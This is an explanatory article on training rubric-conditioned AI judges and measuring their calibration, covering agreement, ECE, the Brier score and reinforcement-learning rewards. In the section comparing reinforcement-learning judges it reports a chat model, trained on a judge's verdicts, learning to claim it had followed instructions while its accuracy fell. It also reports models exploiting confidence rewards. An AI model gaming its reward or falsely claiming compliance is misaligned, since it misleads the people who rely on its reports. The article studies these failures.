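# Training AI judges to follow rubrics and reference answers: does it improve calibration?

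## What is a rubric-conditioned judge, and what would it mean for one to be calibrated?

A judge is a language model that scores, compares, or passes and fails answers written by other models or people. Developers use judges mostly because human grading is slow. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that grading customer-service conversations by hand took 24 to 36 minutes each, so a full working day covered 10 to 15 of them. Older automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, are fast, but *PROMETHEUS 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) points out that they mark down good answers that differ from the reference. A judge avoids some of this problem, and it can also grade by a standard that its user writes down. Researchers often use the word "calibration", which has several meanings, when they discuss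 whether to trust a judge's grades.

### One reply, two rubrics

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken, and the shop's assistant replies, "hey, so sorry about that! you've got 30 days from delivery to send it back and we'll refund your card :)". If this is exactly the shop's policy, someone grading the reply for factual accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5 should give it a 5, while someone grading it for formality should give it a 2, perhaps a 1. Both graders would be right, so we can't say how good the reply is without first saying what to grade it on.

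*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. A rubric often also describes what earns each score. For formality, a 1 might mean slang and emoticons throughout, and a 5 might mean a reply fit for a solicitor's letter. A criterion is a single requirement within a rubric, such as "gives the 30-day limit", which an answer can meet or fail.

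The judge may also see a reference answer, which the user supplies for comparison and takes to be correct or excellent. *PROMETHEUS* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses a reference answer that would earn a 5, so that the judge can compare two texts and need not solve the task. A reference answer has to fit the rubric as well as the question. In the kettle example, a courteous letter with the same 30 days and the same refund would work under both rubrics, but a chatty, accurate one would work only under the accuracy rubric.

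Kim and colleagues put these pieces together in *PROMETHEUS 2* as a function:

$$f:\ (\text{instruction},\ \text{response},\ \text{reference answer},\ \text{rubric}) \mapsto (\text{written feedback},\ \text{score})$$

The judge writes its feedback before the score because earlier experiments found that this order brings its scores closer to human ones. A rubric-conditioned judge is any judge that receives a rubric as input with each case and should base its verdict on that rubric.

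The score can take different forms. In pointwise grading, the judge rates one answer on a scale, usually 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers. For example, a second reply to the kettle customer that was impeccably formal but wrongly gave the limit as 14 days should win under the formality rubric and lose under the accuracy rubric. In binary grading, the judge decides whether one answer meets a requirement. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to do all three from the same kind of input.

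Binary verdicts can also add up to a score. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, have the judge return $a_k = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it fails, and then take a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the accuracy rubric gives the 30-day limit a weight of 2, and the starting date and the refund a weight of 1 each. A reply that gets the limit and the date right but leaves out the refund scores (2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The arithmetic is easy to inspect, but with few criteria, many different answers get the same score.

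### Where the criteria come from

Some judges take no rubric as input. A conventional reward model, the kind of scorer developers use to train chat models on human preferences, returns one number for an answer, and the idea of quality it learned from its training data is implicit in its weights. Such a model can't give the kettle reply both a 5 and a 2. Anugraha and colleagues ask whether a score of 0.6543 from such a model would measure helpfulness, correctness, coherence, or some mixture. Naming the dimensions before training partly solves this problem. The reward model ArmoRM has named dimensions that include helpfulness and harmlessness, but a user who also wants to score formality has to retrain it.

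The simplest way to get a judge that takes any rubric is to write the rubric into the instructions of a general-purpose model. This is called a prompted judge. It needs no grading data because it isn't trained to grade, and its users rely on its general ability to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues call this approach expensive and hard to control. In 2023, Kim and colleagues put the cost of grading four models on 1,000 cases with GPT-4 at over $2,000. They also complained that the provider could change the model at any time, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

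Everything that follows is about the remaining design, in which developers adjust a model's weights on examples of grading, each with its own rubric. They hope the model learns how to apply rubrics in general, rather than learning particular ones, so that it can handle an unseen rubric, meaning one that was not in its training data.

This trained judge and the prompted one take the same four inputs and return feedback and a score. Including a rubric in the input doesn't prove that the judge uses it. If long, polite answers earned high scores throughout the training data, a model could learn to reward length and politeness and still produce sensible-looking verdicts. A cue like this, which predicts the training labels without requiring the judge to apply the rubric, is a shortcut. A simple check is to keep the kettle reply fixed, swap the rubric, and see whether the score moves from 5 to 2.

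### Agreement

Authors use "calibrated" for quite different properties, so it helps to give each one its own name. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), a calibrated judge is one whose expressed confidence matches its accuracy. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), "score calibration" means correcting judges that score consistently above or below human annotators. Jiang and colleagues call a training reward calibrated because, under their assumptions, it exceeds one half exactly when the judge's average score is higher for the answer that people preferred. This property concerns only the order of the two average scores.

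Agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts track human verdicts. For pairwise and binary grading, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which judge and human give the same verdict. For scores, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. With human scores $x_i$ and judge scores $y_i$, and a bar marking an average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\ \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

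Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, which often appear beside it, use only the order of the scores.

Accuracy has a weakness that Cohen's kappa tries to repair, namely that two graders will often agree by luck. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

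$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a human and a judge each pass 80% of replies. If their verdicts were independent, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. An observed agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both quantities for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of human-graded comparisons, and warn that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The warning is sound, but chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes cases that humans called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so some of the gap likely comes from using different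 sets of cases.

### Score calibration

A judge has good score calibration when its scores have the same level and spread as human scores, so that a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person. A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores even if the judge uses the scale differently.

If a human scores five replies 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the judge is one point higher every time. The averages are 2.4 and 3.4, so each reply is the same distance above or below the average in both lists, and the Pearson correlation is 1. But exact agreement is 0%, compared with 20% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.25.

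Two statistics can reveal the problem. The signed bias is the average of $y_i - x_i$, here +1. The mean absolute error is the average of $|y_i - x_i|$, here also 1. They differ in size when a judge is too generous on some answers and too harsh on others, because opposite errors cancel in the bias but not in the absolute error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both alongside the correlation, which is still uncommon.

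How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. If the judge scores two chatbots' replies a point too high, the comparison between the chatbots is unaffected. But a shop that sends out every reply scoring 4 or more would, in the example, send two replies where the human grader would have sent one.

A judge can also get the spread of scores wrong. If its scores follow $y = a + bx$, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ is 1 for any positive $b$, so correlation can't show whether the judge exaggerates or shrinks differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked the methods under test as a human rater did but reported a gap between them 2.8 times larger, so the two gave very different estimates of the size of the improvement. That comparison rests on one rater and 20 pairs, and it isn't known whether the judge or the human was nearer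 the truth.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) built a test around this concern in *Judge's Verdict*. They first required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. They then checked whether the judge's kappa with the human graders was as good as the graders' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. Of 54 models, 36 passed the correlation test and 27 passed both, so nine would have looked fine on correlation alone. Kappa is not a pure measure of score calibration, however, because both scattered disagreements and a constant shift lower it.

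If comparison with human scores shows that a judge consistently scores one point too high, subtracting one point corrects it. *Who Judges the Judge?* uses a more flexible correction, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from judge scores to human scores. But rubric-conditioned judges are useful mainly because they can grade by a newly written rubric, for which no human scores exist yet, and a correction learned on other rubrics may not carry over. Singh and colleagues gave people and judges the same rubric definitions. In telecom conversations, their average scores nearly matched on turn efficiency, but on the safety of irreversible actions the human average was four to six times the judges'.

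### Confidence calibration

The last property concerns how sure the judge is. Confidence calibration is whether verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it as a condition on every confidence level $p$:

$$P(\text{verdict correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare three ways to measure a judge's confidence: asking the judge for a number along with its verdict, running the judge ten times and counting how often the majority verdict appears, and reading the probability that the model assigns to the verdict word. These methods can give different figures for the same case, so a claim that a judge is calibrated always applies to the judge together with the method used to measure its confidence.

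The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ verdicts into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a judge gives 100 pass-or-fail verdicts. It gives 60 of them with 95% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This judge is overconfident, and most of the error comes from the 95%-confidence verdicts, which a user would be most inclined to accept without checking.

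A judge can have a low ECE and still be a poor judge. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts the most common class and uses that class's frequency as its confidence. The equivalent judge passes every reply with 70% confidence when 70% of replies deserve to pass. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its kappa is also 0, which is no better than chance. ECE also depends on how one groups the confidences, which matters when nearly all of them are near the top of the range.

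For these reasons many authors add the Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the judge with 100 verdicts scores 0.2095. If it had given every verdict the same 70% confidence, its ECE would have fallen to 0, but its Brier score would have been practically unchanged at 0.21, because a constant confidence does not help identify doubtful cases. With calibrated confidences of 80% and 55%, it would have scored 0.195. Identifying doubtful cases is the main practical use of confidence, since it lets a shop accept the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a person.

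All of this assumes that "correct" has a clear meaning. In pairwise and binary grading, it usually means matching the human verdict. On a five-point scale, someone must first decide whether the judge's 4 counts as correct when the human gave a 5. When human graders disagree, what counts as correct also depends partly on which graders were asked.

Pooling results across rubrics can hide a rubric-conditioned judge's calibration errors. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence in every verdict, and is right 90% of the time on formality and 70% of the time on accuracy. With equal numbers of each, the pooled ECE is 0. But someone who uses only the accuracy rubric will find 30% of the verdicts wrong after expecting 20%. For a judge that accepts any rubric, it is therefore more useful to require that its confidence match how often it is right under each rubric separately. The level and spread of its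 scores should also be right under each rubric.

### What papers on trained judges report

Most of them report only agreement. *PROMETHEUS* and *PROMETHEUS 2* give correlations for scores and accuracy for comparisons, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* compares judges by their accuracy on benchmarks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes the wider literature on judges as concerned mainly with agreement, ranking quality and known biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, lists agreement rate, kappa and correlation as the common measures. Norman and colleagues left ECE and the Brier score to later work because most providers do not reveal the probabilities behind a verdict. That is a real obstacle, but researchers can still ask the judge for a numerical confidence or run it ten times without access to those probabilities.

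So a judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores without matching them. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.897 between PROMETHEUS and human graders across 45 rubrics. Adding a point to every score the model gave would not change that correlation.

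## How is a judge trained to use the criteria it is given?

To build PROMETHEUS, which reached a correlation of 0.897, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat, a general chat model, to imitate 100,000 evaluations written by GPT-4. Training an existing model on inputs paired with desired outputs is called supervised fine-tuning. Later methods either changed what the judge imitates or rewarded it for correct verdicts. In both cases the model learns whatever improves its training result, and it can often do well without relying much on the rubric. A useful question about each method is therefore how much worse a judge would do in training if it ignored the rubric.

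### Imitating written evaluations

Each training example has an input and a target. PROMETHEUS's input starts with a task description, which tells the model to assess the response strictly by the rubric, followed by the instruction, the response, the reference answer and the rubric. The target contains the feedback, a separator and the score. Here is an invented example in that format, with the kettle reply and a formality rubric.

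| Part | Text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a whole-number score from 1 to 5. | No |
| Instruction | A customer reports that a kettle arrived broken. Reply on behalf of the shop. | No |
| Response to grade | hey, so sorry about that! you've got 30 days from delivery to send it back and we'll refund your card :) | No |
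| Reference answer (score 5) | Dear Customer, We apologise that your kettle arrived damaged. You may return it within 30 days of delivery, and we will refund the full price to your card. Yours faithfully, Customer Service | No |
| Rubric | Is the reply formal enough for a business letter? Score 1: slang and emoticons throughout. Score 2: mostly casual, with some plain wording. Score 3: neutral, with several casual phrases. Score 4: formal, with one or two lapses. Score 5: formal throughout. | No |
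| Feedback | The reply covers the return period and the refund, but its wording is casual. It opens with "hey", uses contractions and ends with an emoticon, while the reference answer opens with a salutation and keeps to full, formal sentences. The plain statement of the 30-day limit saves it from the lowest score. So the overall score is 2. | Yes |
| Separator | The word RESULT, in capitals and square brackets | Yes |
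| Score | 2 | Yes |

Kim and colleagues found that they needed a separator to keep the trained model's output from degenerating. The separator also lets a program find the score. Untrained Llama-2-Chat gave its scores in so many different forms that the researchers had to write extra rules to extract them.

Training goes through the target one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position the model has the input and the earlier part of the target, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which Anugraha and colleagues also use for R3. For a single example it is

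$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the target, $T$ is the number of tokens in the target, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all examples. A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The loss includes only the target's tokens because Kim and colleagues found that training on the prompt as well produced a poor judge.

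In the example, the score is one token and the feedback is about 70, so nearly all the loss comes from the feedback. Kim and colleagues also told GPT-4 to state the overall score in the last sentence of its feedback, so a judge trained on that feedback only has to copy the number after the separator. The probability of the final score is therefore a poor measure of the judge's confidence, because it will usually be close to 1 even in a borderline case.

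The loss on the feedback also rewards using the rubric, because words like "casual" and "emoticon" are much easier to predict from a rubric about formality. But GPT-4 wrote each of the 20,000 instructions for a single rubric, so the model never had to give the same response a 5 under one rubric and a 2 under another. The model can sometimes infer the criterion from the instruction, since an instruction to write to one's boss suggests that formality matters. The model can also partly estimate the score from how far the response falls short of the reference answer. These shortcuts may be why leaving the rubric out of training did little harm on rubrics from the training set.

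### Criteria in the data but not in the input

Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge from 2023, provides a contrast. As far as is known, its developers gave GPT-4 written criteria when they collected the training judgments, but left those criteria out of Auto-J's input. If so, the loss can only reward Auto-J for storing the criteria in its weights, along with some sense of which criteria suit which kind of question, rather than for reading criteria it is given.

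This is convenient for users who would rather not write a rubric. But as with a conventional reward model, they give up control over the scoring, because the training would not teach the judge to change its score when a user added a rubric to the prompt.

Auto-J does about as well as PROMETHEUS when the rubric names a common quality. In *PROMETHEUS 2*, Kim and colleagues tested both judges on FLASK, a benchmark with 12 broad rubrics such as readability and conciseness. Auto-J's correlation with human scores was 0.473, slightly above the 0.449 of the 13-billion-parameter PROMETHEUS. (PROMETHEUS's 0.897 came from another set of rubrics.) On Feedback Bench, which has far more specific rubrics, PROMETHEUS scored 0.860 and Auto-J 0.637. But that test favors PROMETHEUS, because GPT-4 supplied the scores and the researchers built the test in the same way as the training data.

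### Merging two judges

PROMETHEUS learned only to score single responses, but PROMETHEUS 2 can also compare two. For a comparison, the input contains both responses and a description of the criterion, but not the five score descriptions. The target describes the responses' similarities and differences under that criterion, then names the better one.

The obvious way to teach both formats is to mix the examples in one training run. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on scoring and one on comparing, and then averaged their weights:

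$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here $\theta_d$ is the scoring model's weights and $\theta_p$ is the comparing model's. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 0.30 in one and 0.10 in the other becomes 0.20. The variant that worked best, DARE-Linear, first discards a random share of the changes training made to each copy and scales up the rest. Kim and colleagues report that merged judges did better than judges trained on both formats together or on one alone. For the same 7-billion-parameter base model, training and merging raised the correlation with human scores on FLASK from 0.377 to 0.545.

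Merging involves no further training, so it adds no new signal that rewards using the rubric. One strength of the comparison data, though, is that the winner of each pair is the response that scores higher on the stated criterion, such as formality, rather than the one people liked better overall.

### Imitating reasoning that reached the right verdict

To create PROMETHEUS's training data, the researchers gave GPT-4 a score, such as 2, and asked it to write a response that would earn that score, along with feedback explaining why. PROMETHEUS therefore learns from explanations of scores that were chosen in advance, but when it is used as a judge, it has to determine the score itself.

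R3 avoids this. Anugraha and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, the task, the answer or answers, and the rubric, but not the known label. They collected its reasoning, score and a short explanation, and kept only the examples where the score matched the label, about 14,000 of 20,000. A smaller set of 4,000 also leaves out examples that a small model got right in all five attempts without reasoning. The student then learns to reproduce the collected text using the cross-entropy loss above, a method called reasoning distillation.

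The reasoning traces in the training data matter a great deal. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, a 14-billion-parameter R3 judge scored 83.5%. Removing only the short explanation lowered the score by 0.4 points, but removing the reasoning traces lowered it to 71.2%, below the 81.5% that the base model scored without this training. Presumably the base model already reasoned before answering, and training on bare verdicts taught it to stop.

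When a trace works through the rubric, many of the tokens the student trains on depend on the rubric. But the filter checks only the final score, so it keeps traces that reach the right label without using the rubric. Many of R3's rubrics for comparisons and binary verdicts also came from templates with three alternative wordings, so they add little to what the task already implies. The 6,000 examples the filter discarded must include many of the doubtful ones, so the student trains only on careful reasoning that ends in a correct verdict. That seems more likely to encourage overconfidence than to prevent it.

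Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use the same idea with a different filter. Their system, ReVeR, has a rubric writer and a judge. A teacher model writes a rubric from the instruction alone and scores two answers in separate runs. They keep the example if the answer that people preferred gets the higher total, which happened for 73% of 41,388 pairs. As with R3, the filter doesn't check each step, so an example with a mistaken verdict on one criterion is kept if the totals are still in the right order.

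ReVeR's judge can also write a short program to check a mechanical criterion, such as a word limit. The training loss covers the program but not its output. Training both models this way raised average accuracy on comparison benchmarks from 57.0% to 68.1%, while the teacher scored 71.7%.

### Rewarding the verdict

Imitation penalises a judge for any departure from the teacher's text, even a harmless change of wording. Reinforcement learning drops the model text and rewards the outcome. The judge writes several evaluations of the same case, a program gives each a reward $R_j$, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Most of the recent judges use an algorithm called GRPO, which in its standard form compares each evaluation with the others in its group:

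$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the judge writes eight evaluations, and six reach the correct verdict and get a reward of 1, while the other two get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_j$ is +0.58 for each correct evaluation and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every $A_j$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from the case.

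The simplest reward is given only for an exact match. The judge in *RoboJudge* (2026), which grades generated videos of robots, is trained with supervised fine-tuning and then 200 steps of GRPO, with a reward of 1 if its score equals the reference score and 0 otherwise. This rule helps score calibration because a judge that is always one point too generous would get no reward. But it treats small and large errors alike, and a judge maximizes its expected reward by always giving the single most likely score.

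For example, suppose human graders give one kind of answer a 5 in 45% of cases, a 4 in 30% and a 3 in 25%, for an average of 4.2. A judge trained to maximise exact matches should always give a 5, which is 0.8 above that average. A user who ran it ten times to gauge its confidence would get ten 5s, so a score that is right 45% of the time would look certain. Cross-entropy doesn't push the judge towards a single score, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the graders' 45%, 30% and 25%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues more generally that a reward of 1 or 0 optimises accuracy and should leave a model overconfident. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which would slow the shift towards overconfidence.

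The exact-match reward also isn't based on anything before the score. Reading the rubric increases the judge's reward only if the rubric changes which score is correct and the judge can't guess that change from the rest of the input.

### Rubric-ARM: training the rubric writer and the judge in turns

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train two models with reinforcement learning. One writes a rubric for a question, and the other compares two answers by that rubric. Both start from Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning needs only questions with two answers and a label for the preferred one. It needs no human-written rubrics, and the judge gets no reference answer. The system, Rubric-ARM, trains as follows:

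1. Both models go through supervised fine-tuning on synthetic rubrics and evaluations.
2. The rubric writer stays fixed and writes one rubric per question. The judge compares the two answers, in random order, and gets a reward for each evaluation.
3. The judge stays fixed. The writer proposes several rubrics for a question, the judge gives one verdict under each, and a rubric earns 1 if that verdict matches the preference.
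4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on a fresh part of the data.

The judge's reward in step 2 has two parts:

$$R_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict} = \text{preference label}] + R_{\text{format}}$$

The format reward requires an explanation for each criterion, followed by an overall justification and a decision.

Xu and colleagues give a statistical reason for training the judge before the rubric writer. With the rubric fixed, the judge is right with some probability $p$, and the noise in its training signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The writer's signal has the same kind of noise plus the variation between rubrics, so it helps to have a decent judge before the writer starts learning from it. When they reversed the order, average accuracy over ten benchmark columns fell from 74.8% to 72.4%.

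Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. The untrained base model, prompted to do both jobs, averaged 58.9%. Rubric-RM, an earlier pair of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, averaged 70.1%. That leaves 4.7 points for reinforcement learning, and since both models changed, those points can't all be attributed to the judge.

The format reward most directly encourages the judge to attend to the rubric. Without it, average accuracy fell to 72.6%, but about three quarters of that drop came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. With a majority vote over five runs, the average drop shrank to 0.7 points. So the format reward clearly improves single-run accuracy on precise instruction following, but there is little evidence of a wider benefit.

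The judge also earns this reward for addressing a criterion, even if it gets that criterion wrong. The other reward, for matching the preference label, can conflict with the rubric. Suppose the writer produces a rubric about formality alone, and people preferred the chatty kettle reply because the formal one gave the wrong deadline. The judge is then rewarded for choosing the chatty reply, even though the formal one fits the rubric better. Step 3 makes such conflicts rarer by favouring rubrics that lead to the preferred answer. That is sensible when the system writes its own rubrics, but less reassuring for a user who supplies their own, because the judge may have learned to override a rubric that conflicts with what most people prefer.

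Adding the two rewards creates a smaller problem, because if each is worth one point, a correct verdict that skips the criteria gets the same total as a wrong verdict that covers them all. *JudgePanel* (2026), which also trains a judge on several rewards, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one.

### How the reinforcement-learning judges compare

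Liu and Wang ran several of these systems on a partly different set of benchmarks. Rubric-ARM averaged 66.3%, and two other rubric-based models, CE-RM and PaTaRM, averaged 64.0% and 58.0%. ReVeR, trained by imitation alone and with half as many parameters as Rubric-ARM, averaged 68.1%. But ReVeR also starts from a newer base model and can run programs, so its higher score doesn't show that imitation is the better method.

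The ability to run code seems to matter more for strict instructions. On pairs built from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, Rubric-ARM scored 70.8% and ReVeR 81.4%. TIR-Judge, which combines reinforcement learning with code, scored 83.0% with 8 billion parameters. Being able to run code isn't enough by itself, since ReVeR's base model could also do so but scored only 70.7% before training.

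A judge can have a criterion and still fail to apply it correctly, as one of Liu and Wang's cases shows. The instruction required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and both systems included this as a rule. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge read the two answers and chose the one with 13 every time.

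A judge that only reads answers can also be fooled. When Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM's verdicts as the reward for training a chat model, the model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It did so explicitly in 56 of its 541 IFEval answers, compared with 1 before training, while its strict accuracy fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Xu and colleagues had reported a rise from 72.5% to 76.2% with the same judge and chat model. The two papers share authors, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference, and the details of the training runs probably matter. Even so, a judge that passes the usual benchmarks can evidently fail when its verdicts are used as a training reward.

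Training the rubric writer on preferences can also make its rubrics less like those an expert would write. When Liu and Wang added reinforcement learning to ReVeR's writer and left its judge unchanged, the new rubrics separated answers better, and accuracy rose by one point. But their overlap with expert rubrics, measured by F1 (a combination of precision and recall), fell from 46.3% to 38.1% on instruction-following tasks.

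Another approach is to leave the judge untrained and improve the rubric instead. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small, 1.7-billion-parameter judge frozen while training the rubric writer and the answering model. The rubric writer learned to put expected intermediate results into the criteria, so the judge only had to check whether they appeared. The judge therefore needs less skill, but this can't help when a user insists on a vague rubric.

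### Learning to score from comparisons

Rubric-ARM's judge can only compare answers, while many users want a score for a single answer. In RUBRIC-ARROW, Jiang and colleagues train a judge to give such scores, using the same kind of preference data. The judge scores each answer separately, several times, and the training method compares each score with the average for the other answer.

Suppose a judge scores each answer four times. The preferred answer gets 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.65, and the rejected answer gets 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.55. The three runs that score the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average get a reward of 1, and the run that scored it 0.5 gets 0. Likewise, the three runs that score the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average get 1, and the run that scored it 0.7 gets 0. Adding 0.2 to all eight scores would leave every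 reward unchanged, so this training does not push the scores toward a human scale.

To avoid ties, Jiang and colleagues score each criterion as the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", instead of 1 or 0. Training rewards any scores that put the two answers in the right order, even if the judge gives a high probability of "true" to a criterion that the preferred answer fails. The scores look like confidences, but they aren't trained as confidences. The 3.0% gain that Jiang and colleagues report over strong baselines is a gain in ranking.

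Labels for each criterion would give a cleaner signal. The judges in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) take one criterion at a time and answer yes or no. One version turns the two probabilities into a score:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If people labelled the same kettle reply "yes" for the 30-day limit and "no" for formality, a judge could fit both labels only by reading the criterion. Cross-entropy on $p$ would also favour probabilities that match how often the answer is yes. But someone has to supply those labels, and preference data is much easier to get.

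### Adding a reward for calibrated confidence

None of the objectives described so far for PROMETHEUS, R3, ReVeR, Rubric-ARM or RUBRIC-ARROW includes a term for stated confidence. Such terms exist for models that answer questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced one called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence $q$ with its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward, with $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

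$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second part is the Brier score from the previous section, applied to one answer. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The $p^2$ term still rewards accuracy. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the reward averages 0.49 if the judge states 70% confidence and 0.43 if it states 95%. A plain reward for correct verdicts would average 0.70 in both cases.

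A logarithmic penalty, like the Brier penalty, is lowest when $q = p$, but it can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than a real attempt. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence would average 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get 0 if it deliberately gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The Brier version doesn't have this flaw, because its average reward when $q = p$ is $p^2$, which is never negative. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

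This can also be done without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) builds a Brier-type penalty into supervised fine-tuning. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the correct label is known, training directly on such a score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less noise. Judges usually have labels in training, so either approach could work.

Another option is to correct the confidence after training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a judge from their own company that reports the probability that a maths answer is correct. They fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on 1,024 labelled answers, and used them to adjust every probability:

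$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

Here logit turns a probability into log-odds, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The judge's ECE was 0.074, against 0.141 for a judge with the same base model whose confidence came from ordinary token probabilities. Both judges had the same correction with two fitted numbers, so the difference came from the extra decision training. The judge with that training is much easier to calibrate than one that follows rubrics, because it always answers the same question. Even so, on problems that the answering model mostly failed, it gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

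## What training data does this take?

A rubric-conditioned judge learns from examples that combine an answer, a rubric and a correct verdict. People have graded millions of model answers, but few public datasets include the criteria behind the grades. Kim and colleagues therefore started from rubrics and had GPT-4 write the rest of each example to fit them, while Anugraha and colleagues added rubrics to answers that already had verdicts.

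### The Feedback Collection

Kim and colleagues built PROMETHEUS's training set, the Feedback Collection, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 detailed rubrics themselves.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, picked at random, and asked for a new one. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics, so that the judge would cope with different wordings of similar criteria. Ten rounds brought the total to 1,000.
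3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, 20,000 in all. A rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, for example, needs something other than a maths problem.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote one response for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback to justify the score. It also wrote a second response worth a 5, which serves as the reference answer.

This makes 1,000 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 examples, with 20,000 for each score. Because the scores are evenly spread, a judge gains nothing in training by habitually giving 4s. Most responses at every score are close to 200 tokens long, so length doesn't predict the score.

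Kim and colleagues also prepared training data from FLASK, whose responses come from 15 actual models, and found the scores heavily skewed towards 5. To balance the scores, they had to cut the data from 67,500 responses to 30,000. A judge trained on evenly spread scores may therefore overestimate how common bad answers are in use.

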